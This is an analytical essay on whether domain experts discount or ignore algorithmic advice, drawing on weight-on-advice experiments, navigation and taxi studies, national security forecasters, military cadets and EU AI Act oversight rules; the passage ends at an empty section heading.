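# Do domain experts ignore algorithmic advice? The evidence for and against

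## The claim and how it can be tested

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, score, classification or forecast that software produces for a person who makes the final decision. A radiologist gets it when a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a judge gets it when a case file includes a computer-generated estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The people who receive this advice are often domain experts, meaning they have training and experience in the task. Many people believe that such advice has little influence on experts working in their own field.

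Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea that experts mistrust algorithms to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book set out the case that algorithms predict better than human experts. When researchers showed such findings to experts, the experts doubted that a linear formula could beat them. Similar anecdotes accumulated for decades before anyone tested the mistrust in an experiment. The anecdotes are also about opinions, which are a poor guide to whether people use advice, since a person can think little of a source and still move their estimate towards its number, or praise an adviser and then fail to act on the advice.

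The strong form of the claim is that experts ignore algorithmic advice in their field and make the same decision they would have made without it. The weak form is that advice moves experts less than it moves novices. The two are easily confused, but an expert who moves a third as far as a student does is evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

Some version of this claim is plausible. Experts often have private knowledge that isn't in the software, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant. Practice improves their unaided judgement, which leaves fewer errors for advice to correct. Those with a long record of being right have grounds for confidence when a program disagrees with them. Experts also know what a sensible answer looks like, so they may notice when the software produces a silly one.

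These reasons do not all support the same claim, though. An expert who spots errors has to look at the advice, accept it when it is sound and reject it when it is not, so the advice still influences the expert. Private knowledge and practised judgement are reasons to give advice less weight, but not to ignore it. Confidence is a good reason to discount advice only when it is justified, and Logg and colleagues cite many studies in which people routinely overrate their own judgement relative to that of their peers.

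### Weight on advice

Psychologists usually measure influence by asking for the same estimate twice. The person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an analyst first estimates 40, the software estimates 60, and the analyst settles on 45. The analyst has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the software's estimate, which is a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, averaging the two estimates gives 0.5, and adopting the advice gives 1.

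Some scoring choices matter for a test of immunity. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, drop those cases. They also use absolute distances, so an analyst who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 35, would score 0.25, the same as one who moves toward it, from 40 to 45. The signed formula would give the first analyst −0.25. In their first experiment, they removed 14 participants who had always adopted the advice or always ignored it. That does little harm in a study of how people react to different sources, but in a test of immunity it would exclude the people of interest. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.3 could describe a group in which everyone moves a little, or one in which seven people in ten do not move at all and the other three adopt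 the advice completely.

People normally give advice low weight even when it comes from another person. According to Logg and colleagues, they typically move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving 50% would serve them better when the adviser is a randomly chosen peer. Discounting means giving advice some weight, but less than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is narrower and means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, when one would have accepted the same advice from a person. An expert who discounts colleagues and computers equally is therefore not averse to algorithms. National security professionals in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments seem to have done roughly this.

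Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion, means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it was the average of other people's guesses.

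People can give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one random person's guess and the algorithmic advice as based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The researchers' benchmarks were 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants favoured the algorithm but fell further short of its benchmark.

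Much of the discussion of algorithm aversion goes back to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about how people respond after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the control conditions, who had seen no mistakes, chose the algorithm's judgement more often than their own.

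Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Examples are a nurse who gives the dose on the screen although the chart contradicts it, and a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software left it unmarked. Weight on advice is a poor measure of the radiologist's mistake because there is no number to move towards when a region is unmarked, so researchers have to count missed findings instead.

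### When a low weight is the right weight

A low weight on advice may be a mistake, or it may be good judgement. Suppose that the person's first estimate and the advice both scatter around the truth without leaning to either side. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the person's errors (roughly, their typical size) and *a* that of the adviser's. If the errors are independent and the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the final error is

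$$(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2 a^2$$

and the weight that makes this smallest is

$$w^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + a^2}$$

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of research, credits this way of combining two forecasts to Bates and Granger in 1969. When the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the formula gives a weight of 0.5, which is the benchmark for advice from a peer.

If an adviser has *a* = 10, a novice with *s* = 20 should give the advice a weight of 400/500, or 0.8, and an expert with *s* = 5 should give it 25/125, or 0.2. Both are making the best use of the same advice, but the expert moves only a quarter as far towards it. So the weak claim could be true of experts who weigh advice sensibly, and it would not be evidence that they are stubborn.

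The expert also loses very little by ignoring this adviser. At the best weight, the expert's typical error falls only from 5 to about 4.5, while the novice's falls from 20 to about 8.9. An expert who gives the advice the novice's weight of 0.8 ends up with a typical error of about 8.1, much worse than working alone. Only accuracy enters the formula, so years of service and credentials justify a low weight only to the extent that they go with smaller errors. It therefore matters whether a study identifies its experts by years, credentials or tested skill.

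Independence is a strong assumption. Developers may train a program on the past decisions of the same profession, and the program and the expert may work from the same incomplete file, in which case they will tend to go wrong on the same cases. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in lockstep, the best weight becomes

$$w^* = \frac{s^2 - \rho s a}{s^2 + a^2 - 2\rho s a}$$

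For the same novice, expert and adviser, it works out as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the novice (*s* = 20) | Best weight for the expert (*s* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | −0.18 |

The expert's best weight on the advice reaches zero when ρ equals *s*/*a*, here 0.5. At that point the advice contains, on average, all of the expert's own error plus further noise, so the gap between the advice and the expert's first estimate gives no information about which way the expert is wrong. At the same correlation, the novice should adopt the advice outright. Above it, the expert should in theory move away from the advice, giving it a negative weight. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) derives this result for pairs of measurements and warns that negative weights require an accurate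 figure for the correlation.

Hardly anyone has such a figure. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that when forecasters estimate their weights from a limited record of past errors, uncertainty about the weights adds to the error of the combined forecast, and the supposedly optimal weights often do worse than a plain average. It is therefore unfair to fault an expert for using a weight of 0.1 where the formula gives 0.2. But a researcher who reports a low weight without measuring how accurate the expert and the software were has not shown whether the expert was right to discount the advice.

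The correlation between the expert's errors and the software's also complicates the argument from private knowledge. Knowledge that the software lacks makes the expert more accurate, which lowers the best weight to put on the software's advice. But it may also make the expert's errors less like the software's, which raises the best weight if the expert's accuracy is held fixed. An expert with a lot of private knowledge can therefore still benefit from software that gets different cases wrong.

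### Agreement is not influence

How often professionals agree with their software is easy for hospitals and courts to count, but it is a poor measure of the software's influence. If a radiologist agrees with a program on 90 out of 100 scans, and would have agreed with it on 88 unaided, the program's net effect on agreement is two scans. An expert who disagrees with the software may still have been influenced by it, because they may have moved their own estimate most of the way towards its number.

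One remedy is to record each person's judgement before they see the advice. However, people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice. Committing to an answer may also make them reluctant to change it, so this kind of study could understate the influence of software that shows its suggestion from the start.

Random assignment accounts for the possibility that people would have changed their minds without the advice. If people randomly assigned to see the advice decide differently on average from those who do not see it, the advice is the likely cause. However, Logg and colleagues, and Bogert and colleagues, varied the label on the advice and kept the number the same. This isolates algorithm aversion or appreciation, but not the effect of the advice itself. An expert who changes an estimate equally under both labels shows no label effect but may still be influenced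 by the advice.

Researchers can also test for influence by giving experts deliberately wrong advice. An expert who follows correct advice gives the same answer as one who works it out alone, so correct advice can't separate the two. But if experts given wrong advice make that particular error more often than unaided colleagues, the difference is hard to explain except by the advice. Bogert and colleagues used wrong advice in the last of three experiments, in which online workers estimated the size of crowds in photographs. The advice was the correct count half the time and double that count the other half. Participants gave the doubled figures about 11 percentage points less weight than the correct ones when the advice was credited to a crowd of peers, and more than 14 points less when it was credited to an algorithm. So people without special training could tell good advice from bad to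 some extent, and they discounted bad advice more when they were told it came from an algorithm. The experiment doesn't show how well professionals can do this in their own field.

When a person's first judgement differs from the advice and only one of the two is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | The advice corrects the person's error | Under-reliance: the person keeps an error that the advice would have corrected |
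| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the person gives up a correct judgement | The person catches the software's error |

An immune expert would reject all of the software's advice, right or wrong, and so would always fall in the right-hand column. A discerning expert would follow right advice and reject wrong advice. If a study includes only wrong advice, both experts reject it, so researchers cannot tell them apart. If it includes only right advice, researchers cannot tell the discerning expert from one who follows all advice.

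### Human oversight in law

Law and professional practice rely heavily on people to catch software's errors. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview says include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

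The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places recruitment, credit and the administration of justice in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one. High-risk systems on the market before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

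*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce looser requirements for human involvement in automated decisions. It also warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Checking that an override button exists is much easier than checking that a tired professional will press it at the right moment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the European rules for concentrating on providers, because the design of a system and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance.

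## Drivers and satellite navigation

A driver who knows the town and ignores the satellite navigation system (sat-nav) is the everyday example of an expert who disregards algorithmic advice. Expertise here means knowledge of the local roads rather than driving skill. This makes the example convenient to test, because nearly every driver is an expert in one place and a novice in another, so researchers can compare the same person's behaviour in both.

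### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a Berlin trial of an in-car guidance system called LISB. In *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, Bonsall and Joint (1991) surveyed drivers who had taken part. On their regular journeys, these drivers thought the recommended routes were poor and did not follow them very closely. They used the system much more, and thought better of it, when they were looking for a new destination or driving in an unfamiliar area.

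A questionnaire can't show whether the Berlin routes were poor or whether drivers just preferred their habits. Bonsall and Joint therefore also looked at choices in a route-choice simulator, IGOR, where they could measure the quality of each piece of advice. Drivers' acceptance of advice was closely correlated with its quality. Acceptance also depended on how well they knew the network, how reliable earlier advice had been, and whether other evidence supported the advice, such as a road that pointed towards the destination. The correlation with quality does not prove that the advice influenced drivers, because good advice is more likely to match the route that a driver would have picked anyway.

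The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes a later experiment in which researchers in Seattle varied both drivers' familiarity with the streets and the system's accuracy. Forty-eight people who were used to driving in Seattle each made four simulated trips. Two went through filmed Seattle streets and two through "New City", an invented place with the same road network, which the researchers disguised by rotating the map and using footage from elsewhere. Each trip had seven road segments, and drivers had to ask the system about the traffic on each segment before entering it. They began each trip with a $15 bonus. They lost up to $2.14 for every segment not on the best route, and half of whatever was left each time they drove into heavy traffic.

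On the first two trips, every traffic report was correct, yet drivers lost more money in the city they knew ($10.34 on average) than in New City ($8.67). They asked for about as many reports in both places but made worse use of them in the city they knew. Since the reports were free and always right, this looks like under-reliance, although the drivers had no way of knowing in advance how accurate the system would be. The researchers suggest that people may have averaged the report with their own picture of Seattle traffic, which would mean they gave the reports less weight but did not ignore them.

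Habit alone does not explain the difference. Before each trip, drivers marked the route they expected to take. If they had stuck to their usual roads in Seattle, they should have followed the marked route more closely there than in New City. But on the first and last trips they followed 48.2% of it in Seattle and 66.7% in New City, and on the middle two trips there was no difference between the cities. Drivers in Seattle did leave their planned routes, but the roads they took instead were not always better.

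On the last two trips, either two or four of the seven reports were wrong, making the system 71% or 43% accurate. Penalties rose partly because anyone who believed a false report of light traffic drove into a jam, so the drivers' ratings are a better guide to acceptance. Their trust in the system fell when reports were wrong, and was lower in the 43% group than in the 71% group. Familiarity had no overall effect on trust, but raised self-confidence from 71.7 out of 100 in New City to 76.6 in Seattle. Drivers rated their own judgement above the system only when they were in Seattle and the reports were inaccurate.

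Earlier simulator studies had mixed results on whether drivers accept less advice when they know the roads. The Federal Highway Administration cites one by Bonsall and Parry, in which people accepted less advice as they learned an invented road network, and another by Allen and colleagues, who used real Californian roads and found no effect of familiarity. Neither study isolates that effect. People in the invented network learned the roads and the device at the same time, so they may have been reacting to the device's mistakes. The Californian drivers classed as familiar with the area may not have known it very well.

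### What drivers do on real journeys

Navigation logs cover many more trips than a simulator can. Lee, Son and colleagues (2010), in *The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems*, analysed about 26,000 route requests made in the Seoul area on two days in December 2009. The compliance rate was 68% in weekday rush hours, 73% at other times on weekdays and 69% at weekends. Their abstract also gives a weekday "route deviation rate" of 6% to 22%, which compares the lengths of the driven and suggested routes, not the share of drivers who left the suggested route. Weekday drivers' routes were 8% longer than the suggested ones on average, and the range covers one standard deviation on either side, from 6% shorter to 22% longer.

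Lee and colleagues found that compliance was between 75% and 79% on trips of up to 10 km and between 65% and 70% on longer ones. Earlier studies had suggested that drivers comply less on short trips, where they tend to know the area. Lee and colleagues attribute their result to geography, since commuters from the satellite cities have to choose between bridges and main-road entrances. A short trip also offers fewer sensible routes, so drivers will choose the software's route by coincidence more often.

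On weekdays, drivers left the route most often near the start, often because they preferred a different way onto the main road. At weekends, they left it most often near the destination, where Lee and colleagues found people missing motorway exits or heading for the wrong place. Deviations near the start probably reflect local knowledge and those near the destination a lack of it, but both lower the compliance rate.

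Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 nonprofessional drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, to find out why people deviate from recommended routes. They later interviewed the drivers and showed them clips of themselves leaving the recommended route. The drivers started 28 trips on their own regular route and 37 on a recommended one. When the destination was completely new, most followed the device all the way.

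The drivers deviated from the suggested route 153 times. Some deviations were missed turns or searches for a parking space, but most were deliberate. Drivers avoided roads that were narrow, badly lit or unfamiliar, or refused to pay a toll when there was no congestion. One man kept to his usual street although his app showed heavy traffic there, and found traffic flowing freely. Samson and Sumi suspect that a long wait at a traffic light caused the app's error.

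Many of these choices were reasonable even if they made the trip longer. A driver might, for example, accept two extra minutes to avoid a dark alley. Navigation software usually recommends the fastest route, but drivers gave a fast arrival time as a reason for only about a fifth of the trips they began on a recommended route.

Some drivers who ignore the suggested route still use the app. One woman took her regular road to work but kept Waze, a navigation app, running for its traffic updates. Another driver said he would switch to a new route if it saved at least ten minutes, but not if it saved two to five, so he was not immune to the advice. On most mornings both would seem to ignore their software, yet it could still change what they do when traffic is unusually bad.

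There is further evidence that sat-navs influence drivers. *Drivers say ‘road ahead closed’ signs are ‘uninformative’* describes a survey about road closures in which the RAC, a British motoring organisation, asked people why they did not follow diversion signs. Seventy per cent said they relied on local knowledge and 52% said they just followed their sat-nav, so some must have given both answers. *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads*, from the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, reports that 54% of motorists had detoured onto a rural road in the past year because of congestion, and names sat-nav rerouting among the causes. The 54% figure does not show how many of the detours a sat-nav had suggested.

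### Does ignoring the sat-nav pay off?

Another recent RAC survey, of 1,601 UK drivers, seems to support drivers who trust their own judgment. TaxiPoint's *Local Knowledge Wins* reports that 89% of sat-nav users said they sometimes ignored the directions, and that doing so worked out for 84% of those who did.

It would be easy to conclude that drivers beat the sat-nav 84% of the time, but the figure is a share of people, not of journeys. Suppose that a driver overrules the sat-nav on ten separate trips and has only a 17% chance of saving time on each. The probability of at least one success is

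$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

If respondents were thinking of any one time when it had worked, a group of drivers who usually lost time could have answered truthfully and produced the same result.

Drivers also rarely learn how long the other route would have taken. They can compare their arrival time with the sat-nav's first estimate, but beating that estimate may just mean that traffic was light everywhere. Drivers may also remember the familiar route as faster than it was, because people tend to underestimate how long well-known routes take, perhaps because driving them requires less attention. Psychologists call this the well travelled road effect. The effect did not appear in the Seattle experiment, where drivers estimated 2.50 minutes per segment in Seattle, the familiar city, and 2.20 in the invented one. But they had also chosen worse routes in Seattle, so they may really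 have spent longer on the road there.

Samson and Sumi compared drivers' journey times with the estimated times for the recommended routes, which most drivers cannot do. The 53 trips with at least one deviation took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the estimate, but none of the drivers thought that deviating had made the trip longer. The extra time averaged 0.13 minutes on trips with a single deviation and 14.63 minutes on the eight trips with the most deviations.

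This is a reason to doubt drivers' own verdicts, but it does not show that they were wrong to deviate. The times varied so much that the average loss of 3.11 minutes has a margin of error of about 3.4 minutes either way, even treating the trips as independent, so the true average could be zero. Also, nobody drove the recommended route at the same time for comparison. A driver who turns off to escape an unexpected jam will often arrive later than the original estimate whichever route they take.

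The 84% may still reflect some skill. Drivers choose when to overrule the sat-nav, and someone who can see a queue ahead has information that the software may lack. TaxiPoint reports that 52% of users in the same RAC survey complained that their sat-nav did not always identify traffic jams. A better test would take many trips on which driver and sat-nav disagree, assign one of the two routes at random and time the journey. The average times would show whose routes were faster, and by how much.

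### Taxi and lorry drivers

Professional drivers usually have both local knowledge and skill, so it is hard to tell which one affects their use of advice. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, partly separated the two. They studied 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, during a free trial of AI Navi, software that suggests routes on which an empty taxi is likely to find a customer. They measured skill by how quickly each driver had found customers in the two months before the trial, adjusting for place and time.

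Skilled drivers were no more resistant to the software than less skilled ones. The more skilled half switched it on for 4.8% of their searches, compared with 5.2% for the less skilled half. When it was on, the more skilled half followed 64.1% of the suggested routes and the less skilled half followed 62.1%. These figures are evidence against even the weak form of the claim.

The software cut search times by 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers and 6.1% for the middle third, but made practically no difference for the top third. Drivers tended to use it when customers were scarce, so Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver with and without the software, adjusting for district and hour. Their estimates are reliable only if, after this adjustment, drivers switched it on more or less at random.

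The top drivers may have gained nothing because they already knew where the customers were. The software would then often have suggested the street they were about to take, and they would have counted as following it without being influenced. The software may also have changed their routes, but to streets that were no better than their own choices. The compliance figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, skilled drivers lost little by leaving the software off. Less skilled drivers lost about a minute per search by leaving it off and did so almost as often, although people who make larger errors should generally give advice more weight. Of the 520 drivers, 319 never tried the software.

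Local knowledge had a different effect from skill. Drivers switched the software on sooner after dropping off a passenger in a part of the city where they seldom worked, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Passengers choose the destination, so this is better evidence than a comparison between drivers who prefer different areas. The result matches the Berlin finding that people rely on guidance more away from familiar roads.

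FleetOwner's *Four reasons your drivers trust their devices even when they lie* (2017) offers anecdotes about lorry drivers rather than measurements. One trucker followed his GPS along a pedestrian boardwalk in New Jersey for nearly three miles before a police officer stopped him. Another, with almost 15 years of experience, thought newer drivers were less aware of their surroundings. He used Google Maps himself but checked it against map books on new routes. In a survey reported in GB News' *Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs*, however, younger motorists were more willing than older ones to ignore a sat-nav they believed was wrong.

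### How far the example carries

The evidence suggests that drivers who know an area use satellite navigation selectively. They consult the device, follow it some of the time and rely on it more in areas they don't know. The evidence does not show that they ignore its advice altogether, or that they are usually right when they reject it.

Driving is also an unusually good setting for learning when to trust software, because commuters repeat the same journey hundreds of times and can see a traffic jam for themselves. In the Seattle simulator, drivers found out after each segment whether the report had been correct. Their trust dropped after a wrong report and recovered after correct ones, although the recovery was weaker when more of the reports were wrong. Even with this feedback, they made poorer use of accurate reports in the city they knew.

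Many professionals get much less feedback than drivers do. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was correct, and a judge who keeps a defendant in custody never sees what that person would have done if released. These experts may be as confident as a local driver but have fewer chances to find out when their confidence is misplaced.

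## National security professionals and military cadets

The best-known evidence that experts disregard algorithms comes from an experiment with national security professionals, who often judge questions that take months or years to settle, such as whether a government will impose sanctions. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), a working paper, reported an early version of the result. Logg and colleagues published it in full two years later, alongside the experiments in which people without special training preferred algorithmic advice.

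### Seventy professionals and four questions

Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals through email lists devoted to national security. Most worked for the US government as employees or contractors. The comparison group was 301 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone answered four questions, saw advice and answered again.

| Question | Advice | Outcome |
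|---|---|---|
| How much does the man in this photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No, it sold 76,230 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December 2016 |
| Will the United Kingdom invoke Article 50, the formal step towards leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes, on 29 March 2017 |

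All participants saw the same numbers, but some read that an algorithm had produced them. The others read that the photograph advice came from "another person" and that the three probabilities were average forecasts from a public forecasting tournament.

The professionals gave advice less weight than the online participants did. The group averages were about 0.6 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.60), which is a clear difference but leaves a lot of overlap. If the weights in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 27% of the professionals would have given advice more weight than the average online participant did.

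The label mattered less. Online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm, whereas the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, but the groups' responses to the label differed only slightly (*d* = 0.23). The professionals therefore stood out mainly for their reluctance to take advice from anyone, rather than for algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues compare the result with an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to advice about likely verdicts.

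Logg and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that algorithmic advice "falls on deaf expert ears". The professionals gave the advice less than the usual weight of about 30%, but they did give it some weight. The experiment therefore supports the claim that experts discount algorithmic advice, but counts against the claim that they ignore it.

It is also unclear whether the professionals' expertise was the reason. Logg and colleagues chose the photograph and the Tesla question because they expected neither group to feel expert on them, while the professionals should have been familiar with sanctions and Article 50. If knowledge of the field made the professionals discount advice, the gap between the groups should have been wider on those two geopolitical questions. But the effect of 0.60 pools all four tasks, and Logg and colleagues report no test of whether the gap depended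 on the subject.

The groups differed in other ways too. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online group. The professionals were also seven years older on average, but age is an unlikely explanation, since older and younger participants in the researchers' first photograph experiment relied on the algorithm about equally. The professionals could win an iPad, while the online participants could win $10.

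The professionals were also not necessarily practised forecasters. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the online group. Logg and colleagues identified experts by occupation, which is weak evidence of how well a person forecasts.

### Did discounting the advice make them less accurate?

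Logg and colleagues argue that the professionals paid for their reluctance with worse forecasts. They measured this with the Brier score, which compares a stated probability with what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$(p-o)^2 + \big((1-p)-(1-o)\big)^2 = 2(p-o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave the event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 30% chance of cyber sanctions. The sanctions happened, so the forecast was off by 0.7 and scores 2 × 0.49, or 0.98. A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.08. Complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

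The professionals and the online participants were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the online participants were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the low weight the professionals gave the algorithm's advice.

The advice was much more accurate on some questions than on others. It scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Article 50, but 1.55 on sanctions. Its average of 0.68 is worse than the 0.5 that a person would get by answering 50% every time. Someone who started at 50% on all three questions would have worsened their average to 0.51 by moving a fifth of the way towards the advice, and to 0.55 by moving halfway. The advice would have helped people with worse first estimates, such as those who were fairly sure that Tesla would reach 80,000 cars.

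The value of following the advice therefore depended on how accurate people were before seeing it, which Logg and colleagues do not report for either group. A difference in initial accuracy could explain why one group was more accurate in the end. It explains less well why the gap appeared under only one label, because professionals who saw the algorithm label should have started out about as accurate as those who saw the human label. This favours the researchers' account, but the statistical evidence for the difference between labels is modest (*p* = 0.042), with only 70 professionals split between the two.

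Three events are also a very small sample for judging anyone's forecasts. If Tesla had sold about 3,800 more cars, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08, and ignoring it would have looked justified. If the sanctions had come a few days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03. A fair test of whether professionals give advice too little weight would need dozens of questions and a record of how accurate they are without advice.

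### Confidence and knowledge

Professionals may discount advice because they are too sure of their own judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that overconfidence was widespread and that two minutes of training significantly reduced it. If overconfidence also explains why professionals gave little weight to advice in Logg and colleagues' experiment, a short exercise might make them more receptive. That would be evidence against the idea that expertise makes them unresponsive to advice.

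*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) found that people who knew more about baseball used a helpful decision rule less than people who knew less, and did worse. The rule was not software, but as with algorithmic advice, people had to choose between a formula and their own judgement.

The baseball result is in one way more telling than the national security one. The knowledgeable fans made little use of the rule, and they could not justify this by their accuracy, which was lower than that of the people who relied on it. One possible explanation is that they could always think of a reason why a particular case was an exception. A rule that is usually right still fails sometimes, and someone who knows a lot about the subject can easily find a plausible but mistaken reason to think a case is one of those failures. Even so,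 the result supports only the weak form of the claim.

For *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023), a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, ran two sets of experiments on how people work with AI recommendations. Participants judged for themselves whether they were experts. Those who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations were easier to interpret. When they could choose how much explanation to see, they disliked the AI less and were also more accurate, whichever level they chose.

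Participants in Hood's experiments said they relied more on the AI when its recommendations were easier to interpret, but their decisions showed no such increase. This is further evidence that people's opinions of software don't reliably predict how they use it.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

A more recent experiment seems to point the other way, suggesting that military training protects against bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, the comparison group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

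Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned from the instructions to use the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

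Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it.

Both figures understate the effect of wrong advice, because people who had already given the wrong answer could not switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

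The results for correct advice are less informative. Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of "algorithm aversion", 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that training did not make cadets more willing to accept good advice. They define aversion as failing to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what 236 people would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. The rates therefore seem to count people as averse even when their first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. The true rate of under-reliance could be much lower than 44%, and it could differ between the groups.

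The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, compared with 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact levels.

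Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning that their trust matched what they knew about the system's reliability. The response was sensible given what they had been told. But the researchers varied the adviser's description independently of whether its advice was right, so the "tested" adviser, which cadets trusted more, was no more accurate than the other. A flattering description can mislead people who adjust their trust to what they hear about a system.

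There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and their better practice scores may partly reflect greater effort. They were also trainees with an average age of almost 23, and everyone learned the identification task from the same short instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about military education than about long experience in a field.

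Accidents involving trained crews suggest that experience does not reliably stop people from rejecting correct automated advice or accepting wrong advice. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people. Errors in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, and established practice at the time favoured the automated settings. Two cases cannot show which error is more common, but the Patriot accidents are hard to reconcile with the idea that professionals ignore their software.

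### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of the job

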